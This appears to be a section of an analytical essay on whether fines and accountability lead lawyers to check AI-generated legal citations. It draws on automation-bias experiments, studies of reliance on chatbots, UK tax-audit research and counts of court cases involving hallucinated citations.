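Imposed accountability might still work on professionals, despite the lack of a significant effect among pilots. Pilots answer to airlines and regulators every day, so the promise of an interview may have added little to the accountability they already felt. Lawyers may be similar, since they had clients and reputations to lose long before courts began to fine them for citing invented cases. If so, students respond more strongly because they feel almost no accountability to begin with, and the student results probably overstate the effect a new penalty would have on professionals.

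The more experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias, so experience did not remove the need to check. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues that they would have expected, which Mosier and colleagues call phantom memory. If lawyers' memories work the same way, a lawyer who signs a statement that they have checked every citation may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

### Warnings against reminders of responsibility

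*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility in a single experiment. The 93 participants, most of them students, played personnel managers who chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. In each task, the researchers planted three errors in an AI dashboard's ratings of the applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the overview.

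Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
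|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is that, in the first task, the warned group opened more detail pages than the group with basic instructions. In the second task, the warned group also spent more time on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were not in the transcripts. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any measure of checking.

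Neither message led to better choices. There was little room for improvement, because even people with basic instructions picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. Across all participants, those who opened more pages tended to choose better, but the warned group's extra effort was apparently too small or too poorly directed to improve its choices. Its members still rated their own decisions at 4.26 out of 5, against 3.72 for the group with basic instructions, so a warning can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

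Kupfer and colleagues also asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard's ratings because they felt responsible for the decision. The group that had read the reminder agreed more strongly, at 3.50 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the group with basic instructions. The software's record of their clicks and page visits showed no significant increase, so an employer who relied on staff surveys would have judged the reminder more effective than the record showed.

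This experiment also comes closest to testing the idea that professionals need to internalise accountability. The instruction raised people's reported sense of responsibility but did not clearly make them check more. The test is weak because the participants were students playing a role for less than half an hour, who did not risk losing a job. Kupfer and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on earlier research in which people performed better when held accountable for how they decided, but not when held accountable for the result. Their own message mixed the two, because they told participants both that they were responsible for the decision and that they would be asked about their reasoning. They also note that people who encounter an aid's errors in training check more afterwards, so a written warning may be a milder version of that remedy.

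### When accountability produces self-justification

Psychologists had studied accountability for years before they applied it to people using automated advice. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999. Wilkins summarises their review as finding that, in most situations, accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know their audience's views.

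Both conditions have a plausible explanation. People who know their audience's opinion can adopt it instead of thinking the question through. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their position to someone who disagreed with them either thought about it in more complex ways or shifted their views. Timing matters because people who have already committed to a decision have something to defend. Lerner and Tetlock call the result defensive bolstering, in which people try to justify the decision rather than find out whether it was right.

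The Avianca case fits this pattern. The lawyers had filed the brief before anyone questioned the citations, and they responded with excerpts and excuses. They also had an ordinary motive to mislead the court, so the case can't show how much of their conduct was self-justification and how much was calculation. A fine comes too late to affect the sanctioned lawyer's original decision, but other lawyers can read about it before they file. Lerner and Tetlock's review therefore gives more reason to expect those lawyers to check better than to expect the sanctioned lawyer to be candid.

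The condition about the audience is harder to satisfy in court because lawyers know that judges want the cited cases to exist, and since 2023 they have known that citing fake ones gets people fined. If they prepare for the question they expect, they will look up the case names but not read the holdings. Deterrence theory predicts the same narrow checking for a different reason.

### Why an interview differs from a fine

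The accountable pilots expected to be interviewed however well they flew. By contrast, under the deterrence model's initial figures, a lawyer who files without checking would be fined for only 6% of drafts (20% × 30%). Scrutiny was therefore nearly certain in the experiments but carried almost no penalty, while courts impose a heavier penalty with a small chance of scrutiny. Nagin's evidence about crime indicates that certainty deters more than severity, so the student experiments may show accountability at its most effective.

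An interviewer can also ask how someone reached a decision, which would be awkward for a student who accepted the aid's advice without looking at the gauges, even if the advice was right. By contrast, a lawyer who checks nothing is not fined if the brief happens to contain no errors.

The experiments also gave people less reason to hide what they did than a professional sanction would. Participants knew that the experimenters were watching, and the worst they faced was an embarrassing conversation, so lying would have been difficult and gained them little. The experiments therefore can't show whether a real sanction would lead to more checking or more hiding.

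Mosier and her co-authors told the pilots in the comparison group that nobody would record their performance, whereas lawyers who sign briefs are already accountable for them. Raising a fine from $5,000 to $15,000 adds to that accountability, and the effect could be much smaller than the difference between some accountability and none. In a law firm, the closest equivalent to the experiments would be a partner who asks before every filing to see the cited cases and hear why each one is there. Wilkins points out that the experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effects last, so it is unclear how long such a demand would keep working.

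### Experiments with language models

A chatbot answers in fluent prose, with no separate gauge that could show the answer is wrong. Recent experiments on how people use these answers have often varied the information users see, rather than what they stand to lose. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies that tested general warnings, disclaimers and markers of confidence. One of these studies measured whether people accepted a language model's answer to a trivia question or looked it up themselves, a choice similar to a lawyer's decision about whether to check a citation.

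Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The finding about sources is only partly reassuring for hallucinated citations, because an invented case also looks like a source. A source helps users who open it, but users who take the mere presence of a reference as a good sign have one more reason not to check.

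*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots, cites earlier work in which making verification more worthwhile reduced over-reliance, as the deterrence model predicts. Checking can become more worthwhile because it is easier or because errors have worse consequences. A link that opens the cited case at the right page makes checking easier without giving anyone a reason to hide errors, whereas a larger fine does give people a reason to hide them.

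*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) compared the mouse and keyboard activity of users who accepted misinformation planted in a chatbot's responses with that of users who did not. Those who relied on the chatbot least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the response, while those who relied on it most kept going back to its text. These are correlations, and careful people may simply be more likely both to work this way and to reject misinformation. A firm that recorded such patterns might still spot an unchecked draft before any error reached a court, until its staff learned to imitate checking by opening the cited cases and scrolling through them without reading.

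## How long people keep checking after an error or a penalty

To last, checking has to continue through the months after a penalty, when the AI mostly works and nobody asks about citations. Psychologists have recorded how closely people check an automated aid after it fails, but only over a few hours. Economists have followed taxpayers for years after an audit, but tax records show what people declared, not how carefully they prepared their returns.

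### Trust recovers, and checking may not fade with it

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops. In the first, each piece of good advice makes a user trust the aid a little more and check it a little less. As long as the aid stays right, skipping a check saves effort and does no harm, so the habit reinforces itself. In the second, a failure makes the user trust the aid less and check it more, and this effect is much stronger.

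The researchers tested this on 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault and repaired it once the student confirmed the diagnosis. To test a diagnosis, the student had to click open certain readings, such as tank levels and gas flows, which stayed visible for ten seconds. The software logged every click, so the researchers could measure checking directly, as the share of the necessary readings that a student opened.

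For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. In each half, some students then saw five correct diagnoses over 30 minutes, and the others saw 20 over two hours. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

Much as the theory predicts, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Among the students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen the early failure checked more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the rest, and this gap did not change significantly as trust returned. Only two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

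The students earned a flat €70 whatever they did, so a single error was enough to keep them checking more for two hours, even without a penalty. But each check in this simulation took a few clicks, and the habit might not have lasted if each had taken an hour of reading.

### What long error-free runs do

Students accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often after five correct ones (six of 44) as after 20 (five of 44). This surprised the researchers and does not support the idea that good experience wears down checking. Two hours may be too short to see the effect, since several older studies found that people grow complacent with systems that are highly and consistently reliable.

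In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues saw a subtler decline in checking. Forty-two students worked with an aid through three 40-minute blocks. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort, and still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. They were less thorough when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which they could confirm only by also operating the controls. If lawyers save effort in the same way, they will keep looking up case names for longer than they keep reading the cases.

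Opening the readings to check the aid protected students less than it seemed to. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. Students who caught the error spent longer on the readings that contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

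In the experiment with 88 students, researchers tested the idea by stopping the simulation right after the final decision and asking each student what they had just seen. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Four of them could not report the readings correctly, including three who remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low.

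A law firm's log could therefore show staff opening every case long after they had stopped paying attention, even if none of them faked the clicks.

### Practising on failures

Some trainers have people experience an aid's failures before relying on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with a plain warning, using a similar simulation. They told all 23 students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to respond to two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter went over the results with them after each session. All the students then worked for another 100 minutes.

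The aid announced nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed a second fault, only 22.2% of the warned group missed it, so they had learned about as much from one failure during the task as the others had from training.

However, training on missed faults did not lead students to test the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and when the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students accepted it. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training tested later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to announce.

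People seem to learn which function failed and keep trusting the others. On this pattern, a lawyer caught citing an invented case would look up every case name from then on but still accept the AI's account of what the cases decided. This could happen even if courts punished misstated holdings as often as invented cases. The evidence comes from very small groups, but a firm that trains its staff on invented cases would be wise to include some misstated holdings as well.

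### Chatbots and missing feedback

The aids in these simulations failed visibly, because the capsule stayed broken after a wrong repair. A chatbot's errors often have no such consequence for the user. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In the first of their four experiments, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one of the two possible answers. The model was right in all, two or none of the first four conversations. The researchers showed students the correct answer after each conversation, but withheld it in the second experiment.

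With feedback, people accepted a consistently correct model's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's advice 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the wrong model's advice 48% of the time and the correct model's no more often, at 38%. People relied heavily on the model from the start and cut back only when they saw evidence of mistakes, whereas the theory of two loops would suggest that they build up trust slowly.

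Even with feedback, students who had seen the model get two out of four answers wrong were persuaded of false answers more often than chance would explain. But Jones and colleagues had told everyone not to look anything up, so they measured how much people believed the model and not whether people would have checked it.

A lawyer who does not open the cited cases learns of an error only when an opponent or a judge complains. A fine is unusually vivid feedback, but it comes once, while errors that nobody catches keep looking like successes. Lawyers who do check will also find fewer errors as AI improves, so they will get fewer reminders to keep checking.

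### Giving up the tool

Some people respond to an error by no longer using the tool. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for trusting a computer less than its record deserves. A 2015 paper by Dietvorst and co-authors popularized the term by showing that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. Abandoning a tool is different from checking its output, although both reduce the number of false citations.

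In the formula for recorded errors, giving up AI lowers *N*, the number of AI-assisted documents, but doesn't change the share of errors that checking removes. In the first year of the original example, 1,000 AI-assisted briefs led to 25 recorded errors. If lawyers went back to writing 400 of those briefs without AI, there would be 15 recorded errors. There would also be 15 if they kept using AI for all 1,000 and their checking removed 70% of the false citations instead of 50%.

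The difference between learning to check AI output and merely avoiding AI would appear later, when the firm bought a new AI tool or a deadline was tight. Only a lawyer who had learned to check would already have the habit. The space-capsule experiments cannot distinguish the two responses, because students who ignored the aid and worked out the fault themselves had to open the same readings as students who were checking its diagnosis.

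### Five years of tax returns

Tax records cover a much longer period after an authority catches someone. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) studies more than 53,000 self-assessment taxpayers whom the UK tax authority selected at random for audit between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09. It compares their later returns with those of taxpayers who could have been selected but weren't. Random selection matters because authorities normally audit people they already suspect, who might have behaved differently anyway.

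More than a third of the audited taxpayers had underreported. After an audit, reported tax stayed higher for at least five years, though the effect shrank over time. For every £1,000 that an audit recovered directly, the authority received about £1,500 more over those five years. In the published version of their paper, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60% to 65% of all audit revenue to this change in reporting. They cite a study of American audits that found nearly the same ratio, even though the American taxpayers knew they had been selected at random.

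Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their reporting, and they did so whether or not they received a penalty. Tax authorities do not hand out penalties at random, so the penalised and unpenalised groups probably differed in other ways, and the comparison does not establish that the fine added nothing to the effect of getting caught.

Advani and colleagues also asked why the effect lasted, and considered three explanations:

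- Taxpayers might come to expect a heavier penalty. In that case the effect should be permanent.
- They might think that the authority was more likely to catch them. The effect should then fade, but equally fast for every kind of income.
- The audit might have told the authority what they really earned, which would make later lies easier to spot. The effect should then last longer for steady income than for income that varies from year to year, because old information about varying income soon goes out of date.

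The returns fitted the third explanation, that taxpayers kept reporting more because the authority now knew more about them, not necessarily because they had become more careful. If an audit uncovers steady rent of £10,000 a year, a return that declares £4,000 the next year will look suspicious.

This is the main reason not to treat the five years as a forecast for lawyers. A court that catches an invented case knows which lawyer filed it, but learns nothing about the citations in that lawyer's next brief, which will probably be different. If judges and opponents routinely looked up every citation from that lawyer, the chance of getting caught would stay high for as long as they remembered the fake one. This would be closer to what happened to the taxpayers.

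The tax data share another weakness with court records. The authority re-audited too few people to measure how honest their later returns were. Reported tax went up, but some taxpayers may have declared only the income the authority now knew about and continued to hide the rest.

### Does compliance drop right after a penalty?

In some laboratory experiments, students became less compliant right after a simulated tax audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a shell would not land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues take this story from a 2006 paper by Mittone. One explanation for the effect is that people who have just been audited think another audit is unlikely, even if the tax authority draws names afresh every year and the odds have not changed. Another is that people who have just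 lost money cheat more to win it back.

A fined lawyer could make the same mistake and think the chance of getting caught had dropped. If the lawyer in the deterrence example thought it had dropped from 30% to 10%, they would put the expected penalty for an unchecked draft at $100 instead of $300. But the effect may occur only among students in laboratory experiments. It did not appear in an experiment with real taxpayers or in the UK tax returns that Advani and colleagues studied, even when they separated people by the outcome of the audit.

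*Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, a working paper on random audits in Norway, contrasts deterrence with an "approval effect", in which an audit leaves taxpayers less afraid that the authority will detect future evasion. This could happen to someone whose evasion an audit missed. The legal equivalent is a lawyer who cites an invented case that the judge fails to catch. In the UK, taxpayers whose audits found nothing wrong did not change their reporting, which counts against a strong approval effect. But most of them had presumably reported honestly, so they had no successful evasion to learn from.

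### Hours in the laboratory, years at work

| Research | What it followed | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Acceptance of a chatbot's advice | Five conversations of up to five minutes each |
| Bahner and colleagues | Readings opened and errors missed | 100 minutes |
| Manzey and colleagues | Readings opened and wrong advice accepted | Two hours |
| Advani and colleagues | Tax reported | Up to eight years |

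None of the research that lasted years measured checking, so the evidence on it comes from experiments that lasted hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects develop over months and years in real workplaces, and that it is hard to say how compressing them into an afternoon changes their strength.

The gap looks smaller when measured in tasks rather than time. The students who saw an early failure went on to handle 20 correct diagnoses, and a lawyer who files one AI-assisted brief a week would need nearly five months to file 20. If checking declines with each correct result, the experiment is equivalent to those five months, and the students kept checking throughout. But if checking declines as the memory of the error fades, a two-hour experiment provides almost no evidence about five months, let alone the decades of a career. Researchers could test which explanation is right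 by bringing the same students back to the simulator a year later.

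## Court case counts and whether other lawyers were deterred

Court records cover more than three years of real penalties against lawyers, a much longer period than any experiment on automated advice. They are mainly evidence about whether penalties deter other lawyers, since every lawyer has had the chance to read about the Avianca fine and the many that followed. The number of cases has still risen every year. That increase is not enough to prove that the penalties have failed, although some judges and scholars draw that conclusion and may be right.

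### What the Charlotin database counts

Most accounts of the trend rely on Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve fake citations. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few he includes at his discretion, and does not try to track every fake citation or use of AI in court.

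Each entry is a decision, so a warning counts the same as a suspension. A brief with one false citation counts the same as the filings in a Puerto Rican soccer dispute, where the judge found at least 55 defective citations.

Charlotin's database held 116 cases when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Willison recalled hoping in 2023 that news of the Avianca case would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. The database held 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. Soon afterwards, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026.

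Most of the American entries in the database do not involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, so the database's total of about 2,000 entries is far higher than the number of sanctioned lawyers.

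Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026, up to 10 October. The total for the first three years, 225, roughly matches the 239 that a federal appeals court took from the database in February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465 such decisions, a little over twice as many as 2025. The number rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, so growth has slowed sharply. Penalties may have begun to deter lawyers, but it could also be that most lawyers who want AI already have it, or that Charlotin has yet to find some of this year's decisions.

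The dates also show when courts ruled, not when lawyers filed the briefs. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who sanctioned two lawyers over a brief filed the previous year. Penalties that other judges imposed after that filing could not have deterred them.

### Lawyers compared with people who have no licence to lose

People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers because they have no licence or professional reputation at stake. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* reported in February 2026 that New York's state courts were not imposing big fines on them. If the threat to lawyers' careers were making a large difference, AI-error cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than those involving self-represented people.

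Cases involving lawyers grew only slightly more slowly than cases involving people without lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) found 114 American cases involving lawyers in the database in October 2025, and 160 involving people without lawyers. A year later, Vaquill found 587 and 885. Lawyers' cases had grown 5.1-fold and the others 5.5-fold, so lawyers' share of the combined total fell only from 42% to 40%.

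This comparison is crude. AI use may have grown faster in one group than in the other, and opponents may check a self-represented litigant's brief more suspiciously than a law firm's. News of fines may also have made both groups more careful. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that professional penalties had a large separate effect that year.

### Which lawyers appear in the record

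Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers in the 114 cases she studied and identified 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

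She describes the typical offender as a small or solo practice that used ChatGPT while representing a plaintiff. But her figures do not show that small firms are more careless, because she has no count of the AI-assisted briefs that firms of each size filed. If practices with up to 25 lawyers wrote 90% of those briefs, their error rate would be the same as that of larger firms. If they wrote 60%, it would be six times as high.

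Even a sixfold difference could have causes other than carelessness. A large firm may have staff who catch false citations before filing, and a solo lawyer can't easily afford to hire such staff. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support in small offices. In the deterrence model, these make checking more burdensome, so the same fine would persuade fewer small-firm lawyers to check.

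### Typical fines stayed low while the largest awards grew

The fines in Rodriguez's tables did not rise as the cases multiplied. He lists 50 federal cases up to November 2025, and judges imposed sanctions under Rule 11 in 43 of them. The median fine was $2,250 in the 12 cases with fines decided by the end of May 2025, and $1,500 in the 19 decided from July onwards. These medians are based on the total fined in each case, which two or three lawyers sometimes shared.

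Judges did begin making lawyers pay the other side's legal costs. None of the Rule 11 cases in the tables led to such an award before May 2025. Between then and November, judges in eight cases made awards of a stated amount, from $1,485 to the $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet*.

Some judges turned to penalties other than fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama found five erroneous citations, some to cases that did not exist. As Rodriguez notes, Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, which deal with the exchange of evidence before trial, so the judge relied on the court's other powers. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment could not deter lawyers effectively when there were already so many similar cases to cite.

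The largest penalties came later. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, two orders in December 2025 and March 2026 brought the total to $110,204.38, including $94,704.38 in legal costs. This was the highest American figure involving a lawyer that Vaquill found, and it reports that the court called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. In Canada, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) described a costs order that an expert called the country's highest.

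Penalties are usually much smaller than in *Couvrette*. Only 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries record a sum of money, and Vaquill puts the median at $3,000, including awards of legal costs. In the deterrence example, a fine had to exceed $10,000 before checking was worthwhile. A lawyer who has read only about *Couvrette* may overestimate the usual penalty and therefore check more carefully than one who knows the median.

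The court record is a poor test of whether heavy penalties deter other lawyers. Cases multiplied while the typical penalty stayed at a few thousand dollars or less, and the few very large penalties are too recent for courts to have ruled on many briefs filed since.

### The argument that Rule 11 has failed

Rodriguez argues that a penalty deters when it is certain, severe and swift, and that Rule 11 falls short on all three. The penalties are small, and the safe harbor can delay or prevent them.

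Sanctions are uncertain partly because federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must find before punishing a lawyer on the court's own initiative. Most ask only whether the lawyer behaved reasonably. Three require conduct comparable to contempt of court, and the one that covers New York requires bad faith. The bad-faith rule protected the lawyer in *United States v. Cohen*, who cited three invented cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had given him, assuming that another attorney had found them. The judge thought this showed "extreme carelessness" at most and imposed no sanction.

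Rodriguez cites the growing number of cases and judges' complaints as evidence that sanctions have failed. In May 2025 an Indiana judge fined a lawyer $6,000 for false citations in three briefs and wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

However, judges see only the lawyers whom penalties did not deter. Showing that sanctions failed altogether would require knowing how many false citations lawyers would have filed without them.

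The table also leaves out cases in which Rule 11 may have worked without the court's involvement. Almost all of the 50 began when a judge ordered the lawyer to explain the citations, not when an opponent asked for sanctions. If an opponent sends a warning and the lawyer uses the safe harbor to withdraw the brief, the judge may never hear about it, and nobody knows how often this happens.

The appeals courts disagree about whether carelessness is enough for a sanction, and this could provide a better test. If the threat of a sanction improves checking, AI-assisted briefs should contain fewer false citations in regions where carelessness is enough than in New York, where it isn't. The comparison would need a sample of briefs from each region, because stricter courts would impose more sanctions even if lawyers there made the same number of errors.

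### What a fifteenfold rise could mean

Recorded American cases of AI errors involving lawyers grew about 15-fold from 2024 to 2025. Under the formula for recorded errors, more AI use or better detection could explain some of that growth. The table shows what the rise would imply for the number of errors per AI-assisted filing under different assumptions about AI use and detection.

| | Detection unchanged | Detection doubled | Detection tripled |
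|---|---|---|---|
| **AI use tripled** | 5 times as many | 2.5 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| **AI use grew fivefold** | 3 times as many | 1.5 times as many | No change |
| **AI use grew tenfold** | 1.5 times as many | A quarter fewer | Half as many |

The 15-fold rise is compatible with lawyers becoming much more careful or much less careful. Determining which requires data on how much lawyers use AI and how often AI errors are detected, and the available data are limited.

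The best figure on use is still from the 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used AI. If that share had grown tenfold in a year, it would have been only about 5% in 2024. If it had tripled, it would have been 18%, which seems more plausible. But the survey measures how many lawyers use AI, and the number of AI-assisted briefs could have grown faster. A lawyer who used AI for one brief in 2024 and ten in 2025 would have increased the number of briefs tenfold without changing the number of users.

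Since 54% of lawyers in the survey already used AI, that share can grow at most 1.85-fold. Cases are on course to grow by more than that in 2026, so new users can't account for all of the increase unless the number of lawyers also rises substantially. The rest would have to come from heavier use, more detection, more errors by the AI or less checking.

### AI errors did not fall steadily

The accuracy of AI legal citations did not consistently improve through 2025, contrary to the deterrence section's assumption that AI systems are becoming more accurate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users at the time, and looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the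 best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

A rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is more than fivefold, and combined with a tripling of AI use, it would produce about 16 times as many false citations even if lawyers checked as much as before and detection did not improve. The newer models also put more citations in each document and drew them from less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

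This probably overstates what happened in court. GPT-5.1 was the last model tested, so most of the briefs behind the 2025 decisions must have come from earlier models, and many lawyers used paid or specialised tools. The test also included no models from 2026. Even so, a smaller increase in AI errors could account for much of the apparent decline in checking. If AI use tripled and detection doubled, errors per filing rose 2.5-fold, which a 2.5-fold rise in the models' error rate would fully explain.

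### Who looks for false citations

Opposing lawyers have more reason to check for fake citations than they did in 2023. Those who find them may recover their legal costs, as the New York lawyers did. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that judges have admonished lawyers for missing the other side's fake citations, and in at least two cases have refused them legal fees or other relief. In a California appeal cited in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the court sanctioned a lawyer for citing invented authorities but gave the opposing side none of the money because it had not reported the fakes to the court.

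Judges are also under pressure to check citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a retired judge handling part of a California case found the fake authorities in a brief persuasive, and learned that they were fake only when he tried to read more about them. In March 2026, an appeals court reprimanded a California state trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. By May, Daily Journal's *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (2026) described California judges who were verifying authorities more aggressively under new rules.

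Software could increase detection much faster than people can. eCourtDate's *AI Detection for Courts* advertises a product that screens filings for nonexistent cases, and Charlotin has built a reference checker. However, *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* (Walter, 2026) still presents automated review at filing as a proposal, which suggests it is not yet routine. None of these sources gives the number of courts that screen citations, so there is no firm basis for choosing a column in the table.

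Automated checkers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, added a set of AI-written case summaries, and had five AI models look for the errors. The best system, which let GPT-5 search legal databases, found 84.4% of them. Its overall score implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a clerk would still have to look up every warning. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary briefs, so the share of false alarms would be higher there.

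Errors per AI-assisted filing probably rose in 2025, though it is unclear by how much. Opponents and judges have been looking harder, so some of the growth in cases must come from errors that would have gone unnoticed in 2024. But even with AI use tripling, detection would have had to improve fivefold in one year for errors per AI-assisted filing to stay the same, which seems unlikely. The figures cannot show how much of the rise came from the AI and how much from lawyers who checked less.

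### From invented cases to misused real ones

If lawyers have taken to narrow checking, as deterrence theory predicts, invented cases should become rarer while false quotations and misstated holdings persist.

According to the descriptions in Rodriguez's table, three of the 12 cases decided between December 2024 and May 2025 involved false quotations or real cases that did not support the argument. Of the 32 decided between July and November 2025, 22 did. Courts were reporting additional types of error, but they were also still reporting invented cases, which featured in 17 of those 22.

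The worldwide figures are similar. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were still the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. By October 2026, according to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

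One law firm may have started looking up case names without reading the cases after it was caught using AI hallucinations. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026) reports that Gordon Rees admitted in October to filing a brief full of them. In December it received a reprimand over citations that "do not support the specific explanatory phrase" attached to them. A third accusation, of misleading citations, followed a few months later. But different lawyers may have written the briefs, and it isn't certain that AI caused the later errors.

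There are at least three other explanations for the pattern:

- **Lawyers changed tools.** A research tool that searches a database of real cases has less need to invent one, but can still describe it wrongly. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.
- **Courts read more closely.** A judge who finds one invented case has good reason to examine every other citation in the brief. More careful reading would uncover more misstated holdings even if lawyers made no more of them than before.
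- **The errors are old.** Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, says in Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* that lawyers often gave her citations that did not support their arguments. Judges may now blame AI for mistakes they would once have put down to haste.

An experiment by Demir supports the first explanation. It used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case without its holding, and asked AI models to choose the right holding from a list. For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The model itself can therefore attach the wrong legal point to a real case, without a careless lawyer introducing the error, and a lawyer who only looks up the case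 name will miss it.

The third explanation also has some support. Liu and colleagues found several citation errors when they ran their checker on briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use. Charlotin's entry for the Avianca brief lists seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones, so judges who looked could see misstated holdings from the start.

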